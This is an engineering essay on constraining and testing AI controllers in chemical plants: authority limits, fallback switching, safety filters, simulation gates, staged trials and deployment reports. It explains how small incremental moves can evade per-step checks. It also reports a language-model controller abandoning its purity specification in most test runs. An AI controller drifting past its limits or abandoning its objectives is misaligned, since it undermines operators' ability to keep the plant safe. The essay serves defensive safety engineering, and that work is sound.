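For the example reactor, let *b* be the normal feed and *L* be 5% of it. If the AI commands 12% more feed, the plant receives only *b* + *L*, or 105% of normal. Trimming the command this way requires no thermometer or model of the plant, so it has few ways to go wrong. The design fails if the plant is unsafe at the edge of the band, or if *b* itself moves to an unsafe value.

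Suppose that each 1% of extra feed warms the reactor by 0.02 °C a minute and that nothing else responds. (All the reactor's figures are again illustrative.) Under a 5% limit, the worst constant command warms it by

5 × 0.02 = 0.1 °C a minute,

so the 20 °C between normal operation and the trip take at least

20 / 0.1 = 200 minutes.

If the AI could add 50%, the reactor would warm by 1 °C a minute and trip after 20 minutes.

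| | 5% limit | 50% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest warming the AI can cause | 0.1 °C a minute | 1 °C a minute |
| Normal to alarm (80 to 90 °C) | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Alarm to trip (90 to 100 °C) | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Alarm to trip if lost cooling adds another 1 °C a minute | 9.1 minutes | 5 minutes |

This calculation uses no information about the AI, so a random number generator in its place, or an attacker who had taken it over, would also need 200 minutes. The argument depends on the limit, the figure of 0.02, a safe baseline and working cooling, and engineers can check all of these without understanding the AI.

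The limit also helps the operator's response count as a protection layer. An operator who has 100 minutes between the alarm and the trip can reasonably earn credit for stopping a sequence that the AI started. With only 10 minutes, the response would fail the 15-minute test that Bridges and colleagues recommend.

The 200 minutes is a minimum only if 0.02 is the highest value anywhere between 80 and 100 °C. If the warming rate started at 0.1 °C a minute and doubled with every 10 °C, the reactor would trip after 108 minutes. The AI's other commands also affect the time. If it could also raise the jacket temperature enough to add 0.1 °C a minute, the time would fall from 200 to 100 minutes, even though each command stayed within its own limit.

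In a plant that tends to oscillate, an AI that alternated between +5% and −5% at the plant's natural frequency could cause larger swings than one that held the adjustment constant at either extreme. Engineers can test for this and also limit how fast the adjustment may change.

The price of the limit is lost production. On a cold night the cooling might support 12% more feed, and the AI could use only 5% of it. The company can work out how much room to give. At normal cooling, the time to the trip is 1,000/L minutes, with *L* in per cent, so even a 10% limit leaves 100 minutes. If the operator must still have the usual 9 minutes to respond when the cooling water fails, the condition is

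10 / (1 + 0.02L) ≥ 9,

which allows an *L* of about 5.6%. A company that did not count on the operator in that fault, and relied on the trip alone, could choose a wider band.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The AI can control the plant freely in normal conditions if a conventional controller takes over before the AI does harm. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by the computer scientist Lui Sha, summarises Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. This is known as the simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) had already addressed dependable software for industrial systems in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*.

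Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the order is correct. If it isn't, a slow but proven program sorts the list again. Recovery is harder in a plant, because the reactor is still hot when the fallback controller takes over.

A decision module receives the plant's state, the AI's command and the fallback controller's command. It checks whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe if the AI's command went ahead. If so, it sends the AI's command, and if not, it sends the fallback's. Its typical failure is switching to the fallback too late.

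Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which break no limit, from recoverable states, in which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. *Certified Control* (2021), on autonomous vehicles, likewise places the switch at the boundary of the recovery region.

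Suppose the reactor's fallback controller cuts the feed and the temperature stops rising 2 minutes later. If the temperature is *T* and rises by *r* degrees a minute, the fallback can avoid a trip only while

T + 2r < 100.

At 2.5 °C a minute, the last recoverable temperature is 95 °C. The switch has to happen before that point because the decision module reads the temperature only at intervals. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for robots, switches when the system could leave the safe region within two monitoring periods. If more than two periods remain, the module can wait for its next reading and still have at least one period left.

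With one reading a minute, the reactor's rule is to switch when

T + 4r ≥ 100.

That means 96 °C if the reactor warms by 1 °C a minute, and 90 °C if it warms by 2.5 °C a minute. If the module took a reading only every five minutes, as the AI does, the second figure would fall to 70 °C, which is below the normal operating temperature. The module therefore has to run much faster than the AI. For *r*, engineers should use the fastest rate that could develop in the next few minutes, because a runaway speeds up.

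Temperature and its rate of change do not fully describe the reactor's state. A vessel at 84 °C with a large amount of unreacted liquid may already be beyond recovery, while one at 92 °C with very little may be in no danger. Schöning and colleagues say that adding a fallback controller seems trivial in theory, and that the hard part is deciding when to switch to it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to make that decision. Engineers can map the recoverable region in advance, which is quick to use but hard to calculate for a complicated plant. Alternatively, software can calculate during operation where the AI's next command would take the plant, then simulate the fallback controller taking over from there. The AI's command goes ahead only if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe.

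The F-16 fighter has a system of the second kind, with the pilot as the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It can act at the last moment because its designers know precisely how the aircraft will respond to that one manoeuvre. A reactor's response is harder to predict when its raw materials vary, so its system needs a larger margin.

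A plant may also need more than one fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) evaluates several fallback controllers under current conditions and accepts a command if any of them could still recover the plant. On the reactor, one fallback might turn the cooling up fully and another might stop the feed. After a loss of cooling water, only the second would work.

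### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter instead sends the permitted command closest to the AI's. Its inputs are the plant's state, the AI's command, a model of how commands change the state, and a definition of the safe region.

The definition is a function *h* of the plant's state. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter permits only commands that satisfy the control barrier condition

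dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here *t* is time, dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes under the command, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. If *h* is 10 and α is 0.02 per minute, *h* may fall by at most 0.2 a minute. As *h* shrinks, so does the permitted rate of fall. Solving the condition gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt),

so a plant that starts inside the safe region stays there, provided the model is right and a permitted command always exists.

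For the reactor, suppose the filter has to keep the temperature *T* below the alarm at 90 °C. Then h = 90 − T, and dh/dt = −dT/dt, because *h* falls as the temperature rises. The condition becomes

dT/dt ≤ α(90 − T).

If *u* is the extra feed in per cent, the temperature rises by 0.02u degrees a minute. With α at 0.02 per minute,

0.02u ≤ 0.02(90 − T), so u ≤ 90 − T.

The table shows what happens if the AI keeps asking for 8% more feed.

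| Reactor temperature | Most extra feed permitted | Adjustment sent |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 10% | +8% |
| 85 °C | 5% | +5% |
| 90 °C | 0% | 0% |
| 92 °C | −2% | −2% |

If the feed is the only variable, the software chooses the closest permitted command by reducing the feed. When there are several variables, it minimises the sum of the squared changes, subject to the barrier condition for each limit. It might then lower the jacket temperature slightly and leave the feed unchanged.

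Other sources of heat count against the allowance. If a cooling fault warms the reactor by 1 °C a minute while it is at 85 °C, the condition becomes 0.02u + 1 ≤ 0.1, so the filter cuts the feed by at least 45%. A larger α lets the AI run the reactor closer to the limit but makes the filter's correction more abrupt.

The filter fails if no available command satisfies the condition, for instance when the feed is already off and the reactor is still warming too fast. Hobbs and colleagues want a backup controller for that case. The calculation above assumes that a feed change acts at once. The real reactor lags by 2 minutes, so at a warming rate of 1 °C a minute it would overshoot by about 2 °C, and the engineers would have to set the filter's limit at 88 °C or lower. The hardest task is to find a suitable *h* for a plant with dozens of interacting variables, where *h* may have no simple formula.

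### Checking each command in advance

A plant that already has a good simulator can use it to test each command the AI proposes. The software first compares the command with fixed limits, such as a maximum feed or a rule against raising the feed during pump maintenance. It then runs the simulator forward from the current state under the proposed command. If every limit holds, the software sends the command to the plant. Otherwise, it sends a substitute.

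*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a safety gate for a language model that proposed new purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. The gate copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes under the proposal and checked the result against nine constraints, including product purity and liquid levels. If the result violated a constraint, the gate kept the last accepted target and recorded which constraint was violated and by how much. It also blocked the proposal if the simulation broke down.

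Rosenthal tested the gate with a 20% step in the column's feed. At the normal operating point, the gate blocked none of 120 proposals. At two other operating points, it blocked 23 and 25 of 120, and the worst control errors fell by more than 90%. The gate limited the effects when the language model abandoned the purity specification, but it did not stop the model from doing so. This happened in 6 of 10 runs, until a one-line change to the model's instructions removed the behaviour.

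Rosenthal's gate simulates the effects of the proposed command over 30 minutes, whereas the simplex check simulates the fallback controller's attempt to recover. A command can therefore pass Rosenthal's gate but fail the simplex check. Suppose the AI lets the reactor cool to 70 °C and unreacted liquid collects. The next 30 minutes look harmless, but a controller may later be unable to warm the vessel safely.

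### False readings and outdated models

If the reactor's thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the safety filter calculates that *h* is still 10 and keeps permitting 10% extra feed. The reactor can then warm by 0.2 °C a minute and trip after 100 minutes. The switch to the fallback controller never happens, and every forward simulation starts from the wrong temperature. The fixed band still works because it uses no reading from the plant. A company can keep one as an outer limit around any of the other designs. With a 5% band around the filter, the reactor would again take 200 minutes to trip.

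Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that signals are still arriving and that their values are plausible. The F-16's system stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a recovery manoeuvre based on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground. On the reactor, a safety system that stayed inactive would leave the AI in control, so a failed check should remove the AI's adjustment and return the feed to its baseline.

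Models also go out of date. Himmel and colleagues point out that a plant's historical data may no longer represent the plant after design changes, fouling or ageing. If a more reactive raw material doubles the effect of extra feed to 0.04 °C a minute for each 1%, the 5% band allows only 100 minutes before the trip. The filter is less affected by this error because the extra feed it permits still falls to zero at 90 °C.

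A source of heat missing from the model does more damage to the filter. If fouling adds an unnoticed 0.05 °C a minute, and the AI always takes the most feed it can get, the temperature settles where

0.02(90 − T) + 0.05 = 0,

which is 92.5 °C. Engineers can correct for this by assuming the worst plausible disturbance at all times. The filter would then permit 7.5% extra feed at 80 °C instead of 10%, so the plant gives up some production every day to guard against an error that may not exist.

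A physical fault can also undermine the fallback controller. If the cooling valve sticks, a fallback that relies on opening it may no longer be able to recover the plant from every state in the recoverable region its designers calculated. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the simplex architecture guarantees safety only if the fallback controller and the decision module run correctly. The controller and module should not share a computer with the AI, which could crash or overload it.

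### Small steps that add up

The 5% limit works because it counts from a fixed baseline. Suppose a programmer instead limits each move to 5% of the current feed. The AI raises the feed by 5% every five minutes, and every move passes the check. After eight moves the feed is 48% above normal. Adding up the warming over each interval gives

5 × 0.02 × 100 × [(1.05 − 1) + (1.05² − 1) + … + (1.05⁸ − 1)] ≈ 20.3 °C,

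so the reactor trips after about 40 minutes instead of 200.

The same thing can happen more slowly if operators reset the baseline to whatever the AI is doing at the start of each shift. A company should therefore treat a new baseline as a change to the safety argument and repeat the calculation. A limit on the rate of change is useful only in addition to the limit on the total.

Forward simulation has a similar weakness. Rosenthal found that checking proposals one at a time could catch a drift only in its later stages. A running total of the AI's changes over a day or a week would help reveal a drift that no single check can detect.

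### Switching back and forth

If a fallback controller takes over at 90 °C and hands control back at 89.9 °C, the two controllers may alternate every minute. Each switch wears the feed valve and disturbs the reactor. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable by itself. It requires a dwell time, a minimum period for the plant to settle before control returns to the main controller.

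On the reactor, the fallback could keep control until the temperature has stayed below 82 °C for 30 minutes. The operator should also check for unreacted liquid before the AI restores the feed. The long wait reduces production, and *SOTER* describes a similar trade-off, in which a region that lets the advanced controller return sooner can also make switching more frequent. The gap between the two thresholds should be larger than the plant's normal swings.

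A smoother filter avoids most of this. With a switch, the fallback controller also needs to track the current command while it is idle. Otherwise its integral term may build up a large correction, causing the command to the plant to jump suddenly when the fallback takes over.

### Limits that block the right command

A limit of 5% in both directions would stop the AI from halving the feed in an emergency. If the cooling failed and the reactor warmed by 1 °C a minute, a 5% cut would slow the warming by only 0.1 °C a minute. Schöning and colleagues say that such limits are usually symmetrical, but the reactor's should not be. The AI could have permission to increase the feed by up to 5% and cut it by up to 50%.

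A large cut in the feed can also do harm, since the vessel may cool and collect unreacted liquid. The company could let the AI cut the feed quickly but restore it by no more than 2% of the normal rate every five minutes. A return from half the normal rate would then take about two hours, which would give the operator time to stop the increase.

The command that a gate substitutes for a blocked one needs as much care as the limit. Suppose the reactor is at 88 °C, the last accepted command was 5% extra feed, and a cooling fault now adds 0.5 °C a minute. The AI proposes cutting the feed to 20% below normal. The reactor would still warm by 0.1 °C a minute and reach 91 °C in half an hour, so a gate with a 90 °C limit blocks the proposal. If the gate then followed Rosenthal's rule and kept the last accepted command, the reactor would warm by 0.6 °C a minute and trip in 20 minutes. With the blocked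 cut, it would have taken two hours to trip. A gate should therefore simulate the substitute too, and if both commands fail the check, send the safer one or switch to a fallback controller.

Limits can also be too tight for ordinary work. In a larger set of Rosenthal's runs, 534 of 590 interventions happened because the operating specification lay exactly on a safety limit. Rosenthal had to add a tolerance to the gate because tiny numerical errors caused it to treat a column that was on specification as unsafe. The gate did correct 318 harmful proposals, but engineers need to leave a margin between the target and the limit before they switch such a gate on.

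If a protection system intervenes needlessly too often, someone may switch it off. During the development of the F-16's collision-avoidance system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable it. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. That order suits a system that its users can turn off. Plant operators should not be able to remove an authority limit on their own, so the plant's engineers can put safety first, but they still have to investigate every false alarm.

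### Safe reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to improve its score, usually in a simulator. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that standard methods do not guarantee that the controller will respect a plant's limits during or after training. Methods that include limits mostly meet them only on average, while plants typically need them to hold at every moment. For example, a controller that averages 85 °C by alternating between 65 and 105 °C would trip the reactor each time the temperature peaked.

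One approach keeps a conventional operating recipe and uses learning only to tune its parameters and those of its simple controllers. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) tests this on a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor. Operators can read the resulting recipe, which they cannot do with a neural network that controls the valves directly.

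*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains the safety filter, so engineers can run it without an explicit model of the plant. The experiments compared it with a model-based filter on three simulated systems. The closest to a process plant was four connected water tanks. Using a learned filter brings back the original problem of trusting a learned system, so the filter has a structure that engineers can verify.

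The F-16's collision-avoidance system is a simplex design in regular service, but its main controller is a pilot. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) tested simplex around neural networks on an inverted pendulum and a small rover in the laboratory. Both respond far faster than a reactor and do not foul, age or build up unreacted liquid. Success on them shows that the switching can work in real time, but it is little help in deciding where a chemical plant should switch.

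*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether to use a trained controller at all. Its method searches for conditions in which the controller fails, estimates the risk, and then accepts the controller, rejects it or abstains. If the method abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. In simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant, 4.4% of the accepted controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method.

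The mathematical guarantee is looser than that result. It allows up to a 10% chance that a controller is both unsafe and accepted, and it holds only if the real plant's conditions match those the engineers specified. That may be enough for choosing which controllers to test further, but a company would still need an authority limit in case an unsafe one is accepted.

None of these process-control experiments took place on a working plant, and Jang and colleagues say reinforcement learning is rarely deployed in the field. But companies such as Imubit sell closed-loop AI controllers to working plants, so there is operating experience that research papers may not report. A buyer can ask the vendor about this experience, especially how often the limits took effect, what the AI had commanded each time, and whether the plant would have been safe without the limits.

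## Testing an AI controller before and after it takes over

An authority limit restricts the harm an AI can do, but the company still has to find out whether the AI controls the plant well inside that limit. The company usually tests this in stages. Engineers train and test the AI in a simulator, then run it in shadow mode, recording its output on live data without using it. The AI then advises operators before it controls one unit directly. If the results are good, the company extends it to other units.

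Some projects skip a stage. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had no accurate simulator for the two sites whose cooling they controlled in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, so their AI learned from the sites' own data. Mistakes there mostly waste energy or make people less comfortable. A mistake at the example reactor could burst the vessel, so its owner has more reason to go through every stage.

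### In a simulator

Engineers don't want a controller that learns by trial and error to make its mistakes on a working reactor. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* adds that chemical plants typically cannot supply enough experimental data for training. A detailed model may also run too slowly to generate enough data, so engineers may have to train the controller on a simplified model.

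The simulator is most useful for rare faults. Suppose the example reactor loses its cooling water once in ten years (as before, all the reactor's figures are illustrative). Engineers can simulate that loss a thousand times, from different starting temperatures and with a stuck thermometer or a half-open valve, and count how often the AI lets the reactor trip.

These counts apply to the real plant only as far as the simulator resembles it. If the simulator leaves out the unreacted liquid that collects in a cold vessel, an AI trained in it won't learn to avoid running cold, and tests in the same simulator won't reveal the problem. Engineers can look for such gaps by replaying past upsets in the simulator and checking whether the simulated temperatures match the recorded ones. They can also test the AI on simulated plants that differ from the one it trained on, such as one whose reaction gives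 off 20% more heat.

The simulator tests should cover the AI both with and without the authority limit. If the reactor stays below 100 °C only with the limit on, the result is due to the limit rather than the AI. The AI should not move from the simulator to the plant if it causes a trip during a fault that the existing controls handle, or if the simulator cannot reproduce past upsets at the plant.

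### In shadow mode

Live data contain faults that engineers may not have thought to simulate. Luo and colleagues found missing readings, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and measurements whose units did not match those in the safety limits. If such a fault leads to a bad command in shadow mode, the command is logged but not carried out.

Shadow mode also tests whether the AI produces a command in time. The cooling AI had to choose one within a minute of receiving new readings. Sometimes it produced none because no option satisfied all the limits it had to obey. The team discovered this during the live experiments, but a chemical company would do better to discover it in shadow mode.

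Engineers can also compare the AI's proposals with what the operators did, but a difference is not always the AI's mistake. Luo and colleagues found several times that the conventional controller had taken a good action that the limits on their AI ruled out, so they relaxed those limits.

In shadow mode, nobody carries out the AI's proposals, so the company cannot see how they would affect the plant. Accurate predictions on past data do not show this either. The cooling team's historical data came from a rule-based controller that never changed many of its commands. Models trained on these data often predicted the outcome from the sensor readings alone. Their predictions were accurate on the old data, but these models cannot help to choose a command because they predict the same result for every command.

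The team detected the problem by changing one command in the model, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the change in the prediction with what experts and past data led them to expect. They eventually tested a few dozen relationships this way, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

At the reactor, 2% more feed should raise the predicted warming rate by about 0.04 °C a minute. If the prediction stays the same or falls, the AI should remain in shadow mode, even if its other predictions are accurate. For an AI that has no predictive model, engineers can instead raise the temperature reading it receives by 2 °C and check that its cooling command increases.

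### In advisory mode

In advisory mode, engineers can compare the effect the AI predicted for each approved command with its actual effect. They also hear the operators' objections.

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators typed an AI's suggested valve positions into the control system before the AI had direct control. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, supplied the AI and describes the project in *"A world's first" is now routine*.

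A company should measure its plant's performance before operators start receiving the AI's advice, so it can tell later whether the advice helped. Evonik and Imubit (2026) planned a pilot at an Evonik plant in Singapore in which operators and engineers receive the AI's output as advice while the two companies establish baselines and ways to measure the results. Evonik will review the results before deciding on any further deployment.

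A single proposal that would have caused a trip should stop progress until engineers have found out why the AI made it, even if the operator refused it. Progress should also stop if operators have begun to approve proposals without checking them, because their approvals then provide no evidence about the AI.

### Why a good advisory record does not transfer in full

In the earlier example, the AI issued 10 wrong commands in every 1,000, and the better broker caught 7 of them, so only 3 reached the plant. If the company judges the AI by what happened to the plant, it will expect 3 wrong commands per 1,000 in closed loop. The plant will actually receive all 10, because the broker will no longer be checking the commands.

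The company can correct this error by counting every proposal that operators refused or altered. It then has to judge those proposals without having seen their effects. Some refusals will have been operator mistakes, and a simulator can help identify them.

The other problem, which is harder to correct, is that the AI seldom has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, because the plant follows the operators' commands in shadow mode and a mixture of their commands and the AI's in advisory mode.

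Suppose each of the AI's commands is slightly wrong and makes the reactor 0.2 °C too warm. Every five minutes the AI also corrects a share *g* of the deviation it finds. If x is the deviation now, the deviation one cycle later is

x(next) = (1 − g)x + 0.2.

The deviation stops growing when the correction equals the new error, so gx = 0.2 and

x = 0.2/g.

If *g* is 0.1, the reactor settles 2 °C above its target, at 82 °C. If *g* is 0.01, the deviation rises towards 20 °C. The reactor passes the 90 °C alarm after a little under six hours and keeps warming towards the trip.

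In shadow mode these two AIs look almost the same. The operators keep the reactor close to 80 °C, so the record contains few deviations to correct and little information about *g*. Advisory mode helps only a little in telling them apart if an operator brings the reactor back to 80 °C every hour. By the end of each hour, one AI has let the temperature rise by 1.4 °C and the other by 2.3 °C, and ordinary disturbances could easily hide the difference.

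Luo and colleagues' experience suggests that this problem is real. They had about ten times as much data from the conventional controller as from their AI, but their models had still not learned some important effects, such as how the number of pumps changed energy use. They therefore trained the later models only on the AI's data. They did not have time to test separately whether this helped.

Engineers can reduce the uncertainty before a full handover. In the simulator, they can start the AI with the reactor 5 or 8 °C off target and measure how it recovers. On the plant, they can let it control the reactor for an hour within a narrow authority limit while an operator watches, and then for a whole shift.

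### One unit in closed loop

Once the AI controls a unit, its own commands partly determine the conditions it must respond to next. The company should start with a unit where mistakes would do little harm and where it has already tested the fallback controller.

Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that an AI trained by reinforcement learning had run a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separates butadiene from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Operators had been setting two of its valves by hand because conventional controllers had failed to manage them.

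The project had started in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the AI in it. The two companies checked the AI against past records, including periods when something went wrong, and against live data. They assessed whether its control was stable, whether the product would meet its specification and whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. During the trial, the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned. The companies reported that the AI needed monitoring but "basically, no human intervention".

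In Yokogawa's account, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators telephoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A trial log should include these calls as well as any stops. If an operator stops the AI early, engineers need to know when it happened to find out whether the stop prevented a failure or interrupted a sound manoeuvre.

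The company also needs to compare the AI with the conventional controller under similar conditions. At their two sites, Luo and colleagues switched between the two controllers every day for three months. They discarded data from the two hours after each switch, when the previous controller was still affecting the plant, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. At the reactor, engineers could compare periods with similar raw materials and production rates.

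A short trial will probably miss the most important faults. If the reactor loses its cooling once every ten years on average, the chance of this happening during a 35-day trial is about 1%. Engineers can safely create some other faults. For instance, they can cut off one of the AI's temperature signals while the safety trip's own thermometer keeps working, or switch the AI off without warning to test the fallback controller.

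The company should return the AI to advisory mode if its commands lead to a demand on the trip, or if the fallback controller does not take over smoothly. It should also investigate if the AI spends much of its time at its authority limit, because the limit then determines the command.

### How much a trial without failures can prove

Suppose an AI runs for *n* hours without a failure. Let λ be its true failure rate per hour. If λ stays constant, the chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is

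e^(−λn).

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a trial this good would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

For the 840 hours at Yokkaichi, the limit is 3/840, or about 0.0036 failures an hour. The trial results are therefore consistent with up to about 31 failures over the 8,760 hours in a year.

| Time without a failure | Hours | 95% upper limit on failures a year |
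|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 840 | 31 |
| 3 months | 2,190 | 12 |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 3 |
| 10 years | 87,600 | 0.3 |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 0.09 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper limit. Engineers may have good reasons to think it is, but if those reasons come from simulator tests, their confidence depends on the simulator and not on the trial. One member of the Yokkaichi staff put the AI's reliability at 100%, but a year without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails no more than about three times a year on average.

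The last row of the table corresponds to one failure in 100,000 hours, the lowest rate a company may claim for a control system under IEC 61511. A company testing one AI on one plant would need about 34 years without a failure to show that the rate is this low. If the AI failed once during that time, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company would need 54 years in total. Therefore, no trial of practical length can justify removing the safety trip.

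Several plants can collect the hours faster than one. Thirty-four units could do it in a year if they ran the same controller on the same kind of process. In *Closed-loop AI and process control*, Rohe writes that Imubit has deployed more than 100 closed-loop controllers. If each had run for a year without a failure, together they would have almost three times the hours needed. But Rohe doesn't say how long they ran or how often they failed, and Imubit sells to refineries, cement works and mines, whose controllers may fail for different reasons.

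The company has to decide what counts as a failure before the trial begins. If only an explosion counts, almost any controller will have a perfect record. At the reactor, a useful definition would include every command that took the temperature above 90 °C and every time an operator had to step in to prevent that.

The calculation is also valid only if conditions do not change. A trial in January and February is weak evidence of how a column will behave in August. Yokogawa and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, extended the test to almost a year, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that control stayed stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. Even a full-year test may not cover operation with an old catalyst, a new supplier or a heavily fouled heat exchanger.

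Retraining changes the controller, so the company has to start counting operating hours again from zero. Yokogawa's two accounts differ on whether the controller was retrained at Yokkaichi. The 2023 announcement presents the AI model's ability to remain in use after the plant's maintenance shutdown as a strength, but the later account describes a new version that started in April 2022. This difference has little effect on the result here, because adding the first 840 hours to a full year would only lower the upper limit from 3 failures a year to 2.7.

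If the AI changes often, no single version runs long enough to show that it is reliable. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day. If a version runs for 24 hours without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 3 a day, which is too high to be useful. The company could instead evaluate the whole procedure, including the training method and the tests that each new version has to pass, and add together the hours run by all versions. This assumes that the next version will be about as good as the earlier ones, which a batch of faulty data could make untrue.

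### Extending the AI to other units

A controller that works on one unit may fail on the next. DeepMind, which developed a cooling AI for Google's data centres, noted that every data centre has its own design and that a model tuned for one may not suit another. Methods transfer more easily than tuned models. Luo and colleagues used the same learning algorithm at both of their sites, and their checklist of data faults from the first made their work at the second much quicker. The company should therefore repeat shadow mode for each new unit, although the AI may get through the stages faster.

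Large plants can also adopt AI control one section at a time. According to Yokogawa (2025), the company introduced several AI agents in three phases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, until they controlled the core of the process that removes acid gases from natural gas. Each phase lets engineers see how a new agent affects the parts of the plant that earlier agents already control.

The units of a plant affect each other. An AI running a reactor may pass all its tests while a conventional controller runs the distillation column that receives the reactor's product. If a second AI then takes over the column, each AI may respond to the other's corrections, and both units may start to oscillate. Engineers should test the two AIs together in a simulator and be ready to switch one of them back to conventional control.

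Wider use also lets a single mistake do more damage. A faulty update sent to 20 units could upset all of them on the same afternoon, and one operator might have to deal with several at once. The company can install each update on one unit first and wait before updating the others. The company should stop extending the AI to more units if a new unit performs clearly worse than the first, or if operators can no longer keep up with the number of AIs they supervise.

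### What companies have reported

In the best-known early case, in 2016, an AI recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres and staff decided whether to use them. DeepMind tested the system on a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off, and reported that they cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

Two years later Google let the AI act directly. Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that the operators had asked for the change because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. The AI chose new settings every five minutes, and the local control system checked them against its own limits. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman said he believed nobody had deployed an autonomous industrial control system at this scale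 before (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018).

Direct control did not clearly save more energy than recommendations did. It improved cooling efficiency by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, compared with 40% for the recommendations. The results for direct control and recommendations use different measures and baselines, and Google had restricted the AI to a narrower operating range.

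It is also unclear how far the case supports reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it for lack of a public primary source showing that the controller used that method. Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the data-centre one. The survey does count their tests, but as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

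At Yokkaichi, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023. The AI used 40% less steam than the operators had when they set the valves by hand. An article in PTQ (2025) mentions an AI that has run a distillation column for more than two years. The article doesn't name the plant or the vendor, but its description fits the Yokkaichi column so closely that they are probably the same case.

In October 2025 Yokogawa reported preliminary results showing that the Fadhili plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less power. It also reported that operators intervened much less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement did not give the length of the test or the number of interventions.

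Evonik has reported savings from an AI system that leaves the operator in charge. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, the company's C4 chemicals business introduced a dashboard in late 2024 for a column that purifies 1-butene. Its model draws on more than a million precomputed simulations. Operators review the dashboard's recommendations before changing anything, and daily steam use has fallen by an average of 6%. Evonik is also developing an automatic link from the AI to its control systems.

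| System | AI's role | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2016 | Advice | Up to 40% of cooling energy | Recommendations turned off |
| Google data centres, 2018 | Direct control | 12%, later about 30%, in cooling efficiency | Performance before AI control |
| University cooling plant | Direct control | 9% of energy | Conventional controller on alternate days |
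| Mixed-use building | Direct control | 13% of energy | Conventional controller on alternate days |
| Yokkaichi column, 2022–2023 | Direct control | 40% of steam | Manual control |
| Fadhili gas plant, 2025 | Direct control | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | Not stated |
| Evonik 1-butene column, from late 2024 | Advice | 6% of steam | Before the dashboard |

Every figure in the table comes from a company that built, sold or used the system. The alternate-day tests are the most convincing, because both controllers ran in similar weather and engineers had tuned the conventional one beforehand. The 40% at Yokkaichi may partly reflect how hard it was to set two valves by hand. Evonik's 6% could include the effects of any other changes at the plant after late 2024.

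### Savings and safety need separate evidence

An AI controller can save energy while making a reactor more dangerous. If it uses less cooling and lets the temperature rise from 80 to 86 °C, the savings look better every month. But if cooling is then lost and the reactor warms by 1 °C a minute, it will trip after 14 minutes instead of 20.

Evidence about safety has to come from comparing the plant's own counts of alarms, demands on the trip system and operator interventions before and after the AI takes over. Yokogawa argues that its AI improved safety at Yokkaichi by relieving operators of manual work and preventing human error. This claim is plausible, but the 2023 announcement doesn't give the number of errors before and after the AI took over.

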